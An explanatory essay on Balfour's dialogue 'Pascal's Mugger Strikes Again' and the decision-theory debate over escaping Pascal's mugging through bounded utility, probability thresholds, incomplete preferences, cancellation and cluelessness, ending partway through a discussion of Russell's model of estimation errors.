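# Balfour's "Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again" and the escapes from Pascal's mugging

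## What does Balfour's mugger argue?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they do not know what will happen. An unarmed stranger persuades a philosopher to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that, by the philosopher's own rule for making decisions, even a minute chance of it is worth more than the money. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020) is a sequel, a comic dialogue of a few pages in the journal Utilitas. The original mugger promised magic, but Balfour, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, takes the stakes from published estimates of how many people may live in the future.

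The philosopher's rule is to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a credence as a degree of belief; 60% confidence in rain, for example, is a credence of 0.6. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the rule is to choose the act with the highest sum.

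The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it guarantees a dry but encumbered walk, worth 5. Leaving it at home means a free and dry walk, worth 10, if it doesn't rain, and a soaking, worth 0, if it does. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the walker instead values the same three outcomes at 4, 8 and 2, their order is unchanged, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Expected utility depends on the size of the utilities as well as their order, so a big enough prize can make up for a very small probability.

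Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the idea into a dialogue. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that the chance of an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God. The mugger, who has forgotten to bring a gun, first offers to repay the contents of the wallet many times over, and Pascal replies that the larger the sum, the less he expects to see it. The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to supply any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep the promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He values his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion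 happy days would make the trade exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected 100 days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet.

### What Pascal accepts at the outset

Balfour's Pascal is a present-day descendant of the original, drinking in a quiet pub. The mugger begins by establishing what this Pascal is committed to. Pascal maximises expected utility. His utility function adds up happiness, so two happy lives count for twice as much as one, and it has no upper limit. He has no aversion to risk and demands no extra compensation for taking a gamble. He does not discount the future, so a happy life in a million years counts for as much as one today. He is also totally impartial between people. Bostrom's Pascal had agreed to all of this except the impartiality, which he did not need because the mugger was offering the happy days to him.

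The later argument depends on all of these. Temporal discounting is the clearest example. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion years of human history is worth only about as much as one hundred years at today's value, and the mugger's sums would shrink too. Impartiality must also extend to people who do not exist yet, so Pascal must count a happy life that never begins as a loss. Bostrom makes that assumption explicitly in the paper from which Balfour's figures come. In the dialogue, Pascal agrees only that most future lives will be worth living, and the rest of the assumption passes without comment.

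The list also limits what the dialogue can prove. One familiar way to resist a mugging is to adopt a bounded utility function, which puts a ceiling on how much utility any outcome can have. Another is probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero before doing the calculation. Balfour assumes bounded utility away in half a line of dialogue and does not discuss probability discounting, so the paper refutes neither. Pascal's declarations are also controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility theory lists unbounded value and risk aversion among the four major challenges to the theory.

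These commitments do imply fanaticism, which Wilkinson (2020) defines in *In defense of fanaticism* as the view that, for any sure good of finite value and any probability above zero, however tiny, some greater good exists such that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. If the sure good has value *v* and the probability is *p*, any prize worth more than *v*/*p* has a higher expected value than the sure good, and an unbounded utility function guarantees that such a prize exists. Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, reads Bostrom's dialogue as an attempt to reduce it to absurdity. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, credits Balfour with highlighting how counterintuitive the fanaticism of expected value maximisation is where existential risks are concerned. This is a fair description of the paper, and a much narrower claim than that the paper refutes the escapes.

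### The pub offer

The mugger tells Pascal that he is about to condemn humanity to extinction. Pascal has heard of Pascal's mugging and recognises the trick, but this does not help him. The mugger hands him printed excerpts by Bostrom, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, three philosophers who have written on the long-term future. Pascal checks online that the excerpts are genuine.

The key number comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, Bostrom supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and he assumes that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) lives of 100 years each. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, would forfeit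 these lives. This is Bostrom's most conservative estimate. Balfour's mugger doesn't use his estimate of 10⁵² lives, which allows for settlement of space and minds running on computers.

The mugger then tells Pascal that a secretive organisation is about to release an airborne disease that will leave the Earth's surface uninhabitable in as little as two years. Pascal gives this a credence of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), since people can make deadly diseases but strangers in pubs seldom know about such plots. The mugger adds that the brewery that makes Pascal's ale also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine. The brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, this is the only pub that stocks its beer, and the mugger has left his wallet at home. He says the vaccine will be ready in time if Pascal buys him a pint. Supposing the plague is real, Pascal puts the chance that buying the pint would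 stop it at one in a million (10⁻⁶).

Because the second credence is conditional on the plague being real, multiplying the two gives the probability that the whole story is true, which is 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a quadrillion. Multiplying ten quadrillion lives by that probability gives an expected ten lives saved for the price of a beer.

Pascal finds one objection. Even if the pint averts this catastrophe, another may finish humanity off later, and he is 99% sure that one will do so before the billion years are up. The mugger accepts the figure and divides by a hundred, which leaves 0.1 of a life. That concedes more than it needs to, because the people who lived before the later extinction would still count, as Pascal himself has just pointed out. (A constant risk of extinction changes the sum in a different way.)

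The mugger then converts the remainder, a tenth of a life, into days, taking an average life to be about 20,000 days. Balfour's archived manuscript values the pint at two hundred days, but a tenth of 20,000 is 2,000. A life of 20,000 days is also only about 55 years, while the count of ten quadrillion lives assumes 100. If years are used throughout, the calculation is 10¹⁸ years of life times 10⁻¹⁵ times one hundredth, which is ten years, or about 3,650 days. Both slips understate the mugger's case, and the argument does not depend on either.

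Balfour never puts a utility on the £2, but an impartial maximiser ought to ask what else the money could do. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents, on average, one young child's death for every $3,710 donated. At that rate, £2 saves less than a thousandth of a life. Even if Pascal had been on his way to give the coins to one of the most effective charities known, buying the pint, as he does, would have more than a hundred times the expected utility.

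### The everyday argument

As Pascal turns to leave, the mugger tells him that the muggings will now continue for every waking moment of his life, though nobody will be following him. Pascal bought the pint because doing so had a tiny chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. But every act has some tiny chance of causing or preventing one. If such a chance was enough to decide whether he bought the pint, it should decide all his other choices too.

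Balfour illustrates this with a trip to buy groceries. Pascal can choose between two shops, and the road to one of them passes closer to an important international institution. On that road he is slightly more likely to meet an envoy who is about to broker a treaty that would reduce the threat of nuclear war. If he collided with the envoy's car, the treaty might fail and humanity's future would be in danger. The mugger concludes that Pascal must drive to the other shop. Pascal protests that the mugger has made this up. The mugger agrees, but replies that the story is still possible, so Pascal must give it some credence, and any credence at all will be enough.

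The earlier figures support this. If Pascal keeps his 99% and values the future at a hundredth of ten quadrillion lives, it is worth 10¹⁴ lives to him, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ hours at 20,000 days per life. A difference of 2 × 10⁻²⁰ in the risk of catastrophe between the two routes is then worth an hour of happy life, which is more than most people stand to gain from their choice of supermarket. No one could measure such a difference, but Pascal's rule requires only that he act on his best estimate of it.

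Pascal answers with a story that favours the other choice. The shop near the institution decorates everything in a calming light blue, and its rival uses a fierce orange. By keeping the blue shop in business, he makes it more likely that some future politician will shop there, stay calm and avoid a rash decision that destabilises the world. He hopes that such stories balance out and leave him free to pick the shop he prefers. But the mugger denies that two equally available stories need be equally probable, and even the smallest difference in probability is enough to decide the choice.

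The mugger concludes that Pascal will have to be constantly vigilant, asking of each act how likely it is to destroy humanity, and that acts that look good may be among the worst open to him. He might even have to commit murder. The mugger gives no example and claims only that the calculation could require it, which is hard to dispute on Pascal's assumptions. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, a difference in risk of 10⁻¹⁴ is worth one life, and someone who only adds up happiness has no separate reason to refuse to kill.

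Neither step was entirely new. In 2007 Yudkowsky worried that if an artificial intelligence calculated every probability strictly, tiny differences between the probabilities of remote scenarios would dominate its actions unless those scenarios exactly cancelled out. Bostrom held that if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on the total amount of existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. He stopped short of the conclusion that Balfour's mugger reaches. He presents his own principle, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb because there are other moral ends. Balfour's Pascal has only one end and has promised to pursue it without exception.

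### Why Balfour calls it more insidious

Balfour's abstract describes the new mugging as "more insidious" than Bostrom's because it relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on realistic credences about how everyday actions could affect it. The point about the facts is sound, because Bostrom's mugger can name any reward, and a victim may reasonably feel that the ease of naming it counts against it. Balfour's mugger leaves Pascal to find the stakes in the literature, and someone who dismisses the Seventh Dimension may still believe that the Earth has a billion habitable years left.

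The claim about realistic credences is harder to accept for the pub offer. Pascal comes up with "one in a billion" and "one in a million" on the spot. His only evidence for them is how silly each claim sounds, yet the result depends on them as much as on the ten quadrillion lives. The offer also still depends on a stranger's word, so a man with a policy of ignoring tall tales from people who want something from him would keep his £2.

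That policy does not help with the grocery example. The everyday argument assumes only that two acts seldom carry exactly the same risk, and it doesn't depend on any particular credence. It also works without a mugger, so nobody has to lie to Pascal or profit from his choice. He cannot escape the argument by walking out of the pub, because walking out also has some chance of ending the world. This argument is most of what is new in the paper.

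At the end, Pascal begs for an argument that would release him. The mugger suggests that he could drop his commitment to maximising expected utility. Pascal, who comes from a long line of maximisers, is outraged, and the mugger says he was joking. Following the logic of Pascal's wager, Pascal then goes to the evening service to worship a God he does not really believe in. Dropping the commitment is the only way out the mugger ever offers, and Balfour leaves readers to decide whether Pascal should have taken it.

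## Would bounded utility or ignoring tiny probabilities save Pascal?

The mugger's advice to stop maximising expected utility is more drastic than Pascal needs. He could keep most of the rule and either put a ceiling on utility or treat very small probabilities as zero. A ceiling is compatible with maximising expected utility, and Kosonen (2022) argues in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard axioms used to derive the rule require one. Either change can protect the victim of Bostrom's original mugging, but Balfour's pub offer is harder to escape, and his everyday argument is harder still.

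### A ceiling on utility

Bostrom's mugger can always offer a more valuable reward unless utility has a ceiling. Bostrom's Pascal is safe if no reward can be worth more than 10 quadrillion happy days, the amount that would have made his trade exactly fair. That is still about 500 billion lives of 20,000 days each. With a higher ceiling he would need to be more sceptical, but some degree of scepticism would always be enough.

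Balfour's mugger never raises the stakes above ten quadrillion lives, so a ceiling on utility helps only if it is far below that. Balfour does not calculate how far, but his figures allow an estimate. Suppose the ceiling is worth *N* lives, counted from a baseline with no further lives. The pint has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving the future, so its expected value is at most *N* × 10⁻¹⁵ lives. If spending £2 is as bad for Pascal as losing one happy hour, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a life, he should refuse only if *N* is below about 2 billion, which is fewer than the number of people alive today.

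A simple utility function with this ceiling gives *x* further lives a utility of *N*(1 − e^(−*x*/*N*)), so the earliest lives count almost in full and later ones count less and less. On the mugger's assumption of a billion people living 100 years each, the next thousand years would contain 10 billion lives. With *N* at 2 billion, those lives would supply more than 99% of the future's maximum possible utility. Pascal would then prefer a guaranteed thousand years of human history to a 99% chance of a billion years. Kosonen objects to bounded utility for a similar reason. It implies that saving some very large number of lives for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any number, however large, which she finds implausible in ethics.

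Pascal might reply that a happy life never loses its value, and that the ceiling on utility only reflects his caution about gambles. But Kosonen shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, a bounded decision theory will sometimes require choosing a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

Suppose a coin toss has already decided whether a vast, happy population exists elsewhere. Pascal can either give Ann ten extra happy years if the population exists or give her one extra year if it does not. The first option is better for Ann, and nobody else is affected. But if Pascal's utility is bounded, he chooses the second, because the vast population would already bring utility close to its ceiling and ten more years would add almost nothing.

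The same feature appears on a larger scale in Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. If a great many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, someone with bounded values may have to conclude that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would achieve very little. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a coin toss in which heads brings 10¹⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the upper bound, a bounded maximiser will refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so adds one second of misery on tails.

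### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A threshold on probability looks more promising, since it doesn't change how we value lives. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes ignoring probabilities below a threshold, whatever the utilities at stake. He argues that in cases like Pascal's mugging, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. The proposal goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in the early eighteenth century.

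Kosonen reports that Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Monton arrives at it by treating fifty tails in a row from a fair coin as something that will not happen. This threshold saves Bostrom's Pascal, whose credence was one in 10 quadrillion, but not Balfour's Pascal, who gives the mugger's whole story about the brewery and the plague a credence of one in a quadrillion, twice the threshold. Balfour's Pascal therefore thinks the story slightly more likely than fifty tails in a row, which has a probability of about one in 1.13 quadrillion.

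Since Pascal made up his credences on the spot, a factor of two means little. Monton also allows people to set their own thresholds within reason, and others have set them much higher. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people usually ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768. With either threshold, Pascal would keep his £2, but he would also ignore risks that he ought to take seriously. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of driving, which carries a risk of death of about one in a million for every 500 miles. Someone using Buffon's threshold has no reason to wear a seat belt on any one journey, though the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about one in a hundred.

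According to the post, Monton answers that people should judge the consequences of repeated choices together, but he does not describe how. Judging them together explains why wearing a seat belt makes sense. It helps Pascal less, because the everyday argument is also about repeated choices, ones he makes all day.

Applying the threshold also depends on how outcomes are described, because almost any outcome becomes improbable if the description is detailed enough. Kosonen's example is extinction by asteroid, which someone can divide into extinction between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon, extinction between two and three, and so on, until every item is negligible. The mugger's story in the pub can be divided in the same way. If the brewery might owe its £2 to any of three equally likely electricity companies, the story becomes three stories, each with a probability of about 3.3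 × 10⁻¹⁶. All three fall below Monton's threshold, so Pascal can keep his money if he treats each company as a separate outcome.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to fix this by grouping outcomes of similar value before applying the threshold. Its author concedes that this fails when there are two million equally likely outcomes, each a hundred times better than the one before, because no two are similar enough to group.

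Tail discounting ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing an outcome more finely does not change the ranking, so this method avoids the problem. But it also removes most of Pascal's protection. He gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, which is two million times Monton's threshold, so extinction is too probable to fall wholly within the ignored slice. The pint still lowers the probability of extinction by one in a quadrillion, so a Pascal who discounts the tails at Monton's threshold does the same calculation as before and buys the drink.

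He could instead apply the threshold to the difference his action makes, and ignore the one in a quadrillion chance that the pint makes any difference. With a threshold slightly higher than Monton's, this would let him leave the pub. But Cibinel (2023) argues that every procedure for discounting produces either fanatical verdicts, as tail discounting does here, or cyclic preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not avoid this dilemma.

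### Small differences in risk

Tarsney explains why both escapes have problems. The usual examples of fanaticism involve a small probability, but most real decisions about large stakes involve a small difference between two middling probabilities. He illustrates this with two choices that have the same expected value. The figures below are his, with one in a million as the small quantity.

| | Small probability | Small difference |
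|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 for certain | 1,000,001 with probability 0.499999, otherwise 1 |
| Long shot | 1,000,000 with probability 0.000002, otherwise 0 | 1,000,000 with probability 0.500001, otherwise 0 |
| Advantage of the long shot in expected value | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who thinks it fanatical to take the long shot in the left-hand column will probably think the same about the one in the right-hand column. But every outcome on the right has a probability of about a half, so none is improbable enough to ignore. Tarsney gives voting as an example. A voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning anyway, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly.

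The everyday argument belongs in the right-hand column. Pascal is 99% sure that humanity will die out before its billion years are up, so neither extinction nor survival is improbable enough to ignore. Driving to one shop instead of the other changes the odds very slightly, and under tail discounting a difference of 2 × 10⁻²⁰ is still worth about an hour of happy life.

Even if Pascal applied Monton's threshold to the difference itself, he would also have to follow Monton's advice to judge repeated choices together. Over a lifetime of weekly shopping trips, a difference of 2 × 10⁻²⁰ per trip adds up to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which he could still ignore. But the mugger promised to trouble him at every waking moment, and one such choice a minute for 20,000 days adds up to about 4 × 10⁻¹³, some 800 times the threshold. If Pascal follows Monton's advice consistently, he has to be vigilant, at least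 as a general policy.

A ceiling on utility appears to do better. With the ceiling of 2 billion lives, a difference in risk has to reach about 10⁻¹⁵ to be worth an hour, which is 50,000 times the old figure. But this assumes that the hour has its full value, which is true only when the world is far below the ceiling. As Tarsney points out, someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and flourish expects the world to be close to the ceiling already. An ordinary benefit then adds almost no utility, while a small reduction in extinction risk still adds some.

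The same correction applies to the pub. Suppose Pascal sees a one in a hundred chance that humanity is about to die out anyway, and otherwise expects a long future. His happy hour matters only if the end is near, so its expected utility falls to a hundredth of what it was. To refuse the pint, he now needs a ceiling of about 20 million lives. If he puts the chance of an imminent end below about one in 50,000, the original ceiling of 2 billion makes him more sensitive to tiny differences in risk than Balfour's Pascal, who has no ceiling. He could protect his own pleasures by measuring them on a separate scale, but then he would no longer be impartial.

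Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case in which the people of a utopia have good evidence that their past was as happy as their present, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. They must choose between two options. The first modestly benefits everyone alive if the past was good, and the second modestly benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. Bounded utility may require them to choose the second, because a benefit would make much difference to the total only in an unhappy world.

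### Why no rule escapes completely

Tarsney proves that the trouble is not confined to these two rules. Suppose someone wants to be anti-fanatical in both columns of the table. There must then be some sure improvement and some small probability such that they always prefer the improvement to moving that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the outcomes are. Tarsney shows that this is incompatible with three principles:

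- Preferences do not run in a circle.
- If one outcome is better than another, getting the better one for certain is preferable to getting the worse one for certain.
- Any outcome could be made better or worse.

A lottery with a thousand equally likely tickets shows how the proof works. Ann starts with 1,001 happy days whichever ticket wins. She is offered a trade that gives her an extra day if any of 999 tickets wins, but takes away 1,000 days if the remaining one does. If she ignores differences of one in a thousand, and a day is a large enough improvement for her, she accepts. She then accepts the same trade again and again, with a different losing ticket each time. After a thousand trades, every ticket has lost 1,000 days once and gained a day 999 times, so she has 1,000 days for certain. She preferred each trade to what she had before, but she must also prefer her original 1,001 days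 to 1,000, so her preferences form a cycle.

Tarsney, who published the paper in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2024, does describe a rule that is anti-fanatical throughout. It compares two prospects percentile by percentile. If one is better almost everywhere and the other is better only across a sufficiently narrow band, the rule favours the first, however large the gap within the band. With a suitable threshold, Pascal could use it to refuse the pint and choose his own supermarket. However, the rule produces cyclic preferences, though the cycles can be extremely long. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the shortest would have at least 10¹⁵ steps, and at one choice a minute Pascal would need about fifty million lifetimes to complete it. He is unlikely to lose money through such a cycle, but Tarsney still regards the cycles as a serious drawback because they show that the preferences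 are incoherent even if nobody exploits them. There is also a practical worry that, if many people use the rule, each can ignore a tiny addition to the risk of catastrophe while the total becomes large.

Beckstead and Thomas reach a related result with a different argument. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

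Anyone evaluating the devil's offers has three options, all unattractive. They can be timid, and at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning it. They can be reckless and take every exchange, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. Or they can deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

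Bounded utility and tail discounting are both forms of timidity. Tail discounting is especially hard to defend near its threshold. It treats a just-below-threshold chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives as no better than a just-above-threshold chance of creating a single life, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

Accepting recklessness doesn't save Pascal either. Given some weak assumptions, Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any guaranteed finite reward. By this argument, a reckless Pascal may have little choice but to leave the pub for church, as he does in Balfour's story.

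Tarsney prefers to escape by letting preferences be incomplete. Expected utility theory requires Pascal to rank every pair of options, even if only as equally good. Tarsney thinks a rational person may leave some pairs unranked, including a sure benefit and a tiny shift in the odds of an enormous one. To avoid ending up like Ann, someone with incomplete preferences can treat each choice as settling a preference. Ann would begin with no preferences about the trades, except for 1,001 certain days over 1,000. Each time she accepted a trade, she would adopt a preference for what she had chosen, and these preferences would eventually commit her to refusing the last trade. Until then, she could behave much like someone who ignores tiny differences.

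This would free Pascal to keep his £2 and shop where he likes without treating future lives as worthless or extinction as impossible. It would not show that buying the pint was a mistake, since he would have no preference either way and could reasonably do that too. Tarsney also does not answer the positive arguments for fanaticism. His only reason for preferring incomplete preferences is that fanaticism is so counterintuitive, which gives no reason to change his mind to someone willing to accept fanaticism's conclusions, as Balfour's Pascal is for most of the dialogue.

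## Can Pascal keep the rule and dispute the numbers?

Ceilings, thresholds and incomplete preferences would all change what Pascal does with his probabilities. He could instead keep his rule and argue that the probabilities are wrong. Perhaps the risks on either side of a choice cancel out, or nobody sitting in a pub can estimate them well enough to act on the estimates.

### Do the risks cancel out?

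In the dialogue, Balfour's Pascal tries cancellation with his story about the blue and orange shops. When the mugger doubts that the two risks are precisely equal, Pascal concedes that they may not be, but says nobody could work out the difference, so he should treat them as equal and choose by the effects he can see. The mugger insists that any difference at all is enough.

That is an exaggeration. The difference in extinction risk has to outweigh whatever else is at stake. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ is worth one life, a difference of 5 × 10⁻²¹ is worth one day of a 20,000-day life, and a difference of about 2 × 10⁻²² is worth an hour. (Pascal's 99% confidence in a later extinction makes each of these differences a hundred times larger.) If the shops' risks differ by less than an hour's worth, an hour's pleasure in the nicer shop outweighs the difference. The risks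 therefore need to be very close, but not identical. If each shop changed the risk by about one in a quadrillion, the two changes would have to agree to within one part in five million.

Some people answer the original mugger by saying that he is as likely to kill a vast number of people as to save them. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, replies that the two probabilities would not match exactly unless some mathematical principle required it. Even if they started out equal, the mugger's promise to save people would be at least slightly more likely to come from someone who meant to save them. Any imbalance decides the matter in Yudkowsky's case because his mugger deals in numbers too large to write out. Balfour's stakes are fixed, so the same answer works there even if the probabilities are only nearly equal.

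In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), another sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Hiller and Hasan defend cancellation. They model their reply on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which points out that other possible gods might reward different conduct. In the dialogue, a stranger suggests to Pascal that if he refuses to pay, one of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. The idea is outlandish, but Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story.

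In Hiller and Hasan's terms, a possibility is decision-theoretically salient once someone has taken account of it in the calculation. They need not have thought of it individually, since it may be one item in a long series covered by a single probability distribution. The mugger gets Pascal to count remote rewards for paying but not equally remote rewards for refusing. Pascal's remedy is to pair each remote reward for paying with a neglected reward for refusing that has the same probability and value, and then ignore both. If a series of possibilities has become salient, he needs a second series that matches it one to one.

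This reply doesn't let Pascal ignore small probabilities in general. If he drives his car, the emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better. These chances don't cancel, so he has a reason not to go for frivolous drives. The reply also works when outcomes are finely divided, which causes trouble for thresholds. The mugger might knock Pascal out at any one of countless instants. A knockout at any particular instant is vanishingly improbable, but stepping back makes it less likely at every instant, so Pascal steps back.

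The mugger objects that he has at least given his word. Hiller and Hasan reply that, by Bayes' theorem, evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A being with transdimensional powers would be unlikely to ask for a wallet, so the mugger's request counts against his claim to have them.

A similar suspicion is reasonable in the pub, where someone who knew of a coming plague would probably do more about it than ask for a free beer. But doubting the mugger does not justify keeping the £2 on grounds of symmetry. For that, Pascal must think that withholding the money is as likely to save humanity as paying it. In the brewery story, paying would help through ordinary causes, since paid bills help to keep laboratories open, and in that respect the story is more like the emissions case than the magic one. Pascal could invent a brewery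 that is secretly making the disease, but he would have to find that story as credible as the mugger's, again to within one part in five million.

Hiller and Hasan write in a footnote that their reply rebuts Balfour's argument only insofar as the tiny risks to future people really are symmetrical to scenarios that had not been salient before. They think at least some of the risks he discusses are symmetrical, so they do not accept his conclusion, but they give no reasons. Symmetry in some cases may not be enough, because Pascal also has to choose between driving and walking to the shops, and by their own account the risks from driving do not cancel out.

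### Does ignorance make the risks equal?

In philosophy, cluelessness is the inability to tell which of two actions has the better long-run consequences. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) used it as an objection to judging acts by their consequences. Even trivial acts alter who meets whom and who is born, so the effects anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argued that this is often harmless. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might leaving her on the pavement, and the evidence favours neither possibility. Equal credences seem reasonable in such a case, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness. The unforeseeable effects then cancel in expectation, so the choice depends on the benefit to the woman. Complex cluelessness arises when there are systematic reasons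 to expect important effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), also treat simple cluelessness separately from the problems of arbitrary and imprecise credences.

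Where cluelessness is simple, the mugger is wrong to demand that Pascal act on some difference in risk. Suppose Pascal is choosing between two identical tins on the same shelf. The two choices will almost certainly lead to different futures, and one of those futures may well be safer. But expected utility depends on Pascal's credences, and if his evidence about the tins is the same, his credences can be exactly the same too. This equality follows from the symmetry of the evidence, so it is not a coincidence of the kind Yudkowsky dismissed.

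Choosing between the shops differs from choosing between the tins because one road passes closer to the international institution and one shop has calmer packaging. Each fact is a feeble reason, but it points in a definite direction. Pascal might have done better to counter the envoy with another envoy on the same road whose treaty would make war more likely. By bringing in the colour of the packaging, he gave himself a second systematic consideration and no way to weigh it against the first, which is a small case of complex cluelessness.

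Equal credences are much harder to justify here. Pascal has one story for each shop, but that reflects how long he spent inventing them, and with another minute's thought he might invent two more in favour of the blue shop. We can also test whether his credences are equal. Suppose he learns that the road to the orange shop has a safer junction, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁹, a reduction worth 20 days of happy life. If he had thought the risks exactly equal, he should now firmly prefer the orange shop. If he still has no idea which shop is safer, his credences were indeterminate rather than equal.

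A range of probabilities can represent an indeterminate state of mind. Suppose the difference in risk could be anything from 10⁻¹⁷ in favour of the blue shop to 10⁻¹⁷ in favour of the orange one. Choosing the blue shop then has an expected value between a gain of 2,000 happy days and a loss of 2,000. On a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some other option is better at every point in the range, so Pascal may go to either shop.

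This ends his vigilance, but the hour of pleasure he would get from the nicer shop is tiny compared with a range of 4,000 days, so it no longer gives him a decisive reason to go there. He has also given up the rule in its original form, which needs a single probability for each outcome. He ends up about where Tarsney's incomplete preferences would leave him, with options he cannot rank, although here the cause is ignorance about the world.

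Much recent work on longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, also denies that the far future governs everyday choices. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments concern a small set of risks and choices. The everyday argument needs something close to a much more expansive view, that the far future determines the value of people's options in nearly every situation.

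Amanda Askell and Sven Neth's *Longtermist Myopia* (2025) discusses why even longtermists might attend mainly to near-term effects. The forum post *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* lists three of their reasons: the effects of an act may wash out over time, they become harder to predict, and there are many plausible arguments for discounting the future but fewer against it. The post's author is most sympathetic to the second reason, and doubts that all effects wash out if the present is a turning point in history. David Thorstad argues similarly in *The scope of longtermism*. According to Riley Harris's *Summary*, he argues that long-term effects matter only in special cases, because they may not persist, and people may be unable to predict them or to recognise the best long-term options even when they have them.

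Balfour's Pascal cannot appeal to discounting, since he has already said that he does not discount the future. The effects of extinction would not fade once it happened, though a shopping trip's influence on whether it happens might well fade. A more promising argument is that the effects of choosing one shop over the other are hard to predict, but this difficulty would have to reduce the expected difference between the shops to around 10⁻²² before an hour's pleasure could compete.

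### How far should Pascal trust his estimates?

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) works out what an expected utility maximiser should do about his own errors. In this sequel, Pascal has lost his wallet and expects to meet more muggers tomorrow. His friend Arnauld advises him to plan his responses now, allowing for the mistakes he is likely to make in a dark alley.

They begin with two equally common kinds of mugger. One kind has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other has a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so his guess carries no information about which kind he has met, and the chance of honesty is the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whichever he guesses. Suppose the mugger offers him a 50% profit by Pascal's estimate. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is really worth about 0.75 of his wallet and he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one,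 the mugger has to promise far more to offer the same apparent profit, and the offer is worth over 7,500 wallets.

Russell's fuller model uses log odds. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and for a tiny probability the base-10 logarithm of the odds is roughly its exponent, so 10⁻¹⁶ becomes −16. Russell supposes that Pascal's errors follow a bell curve on this scale, so he is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. But the high guesses raise the average more than the low ones lower it. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value.

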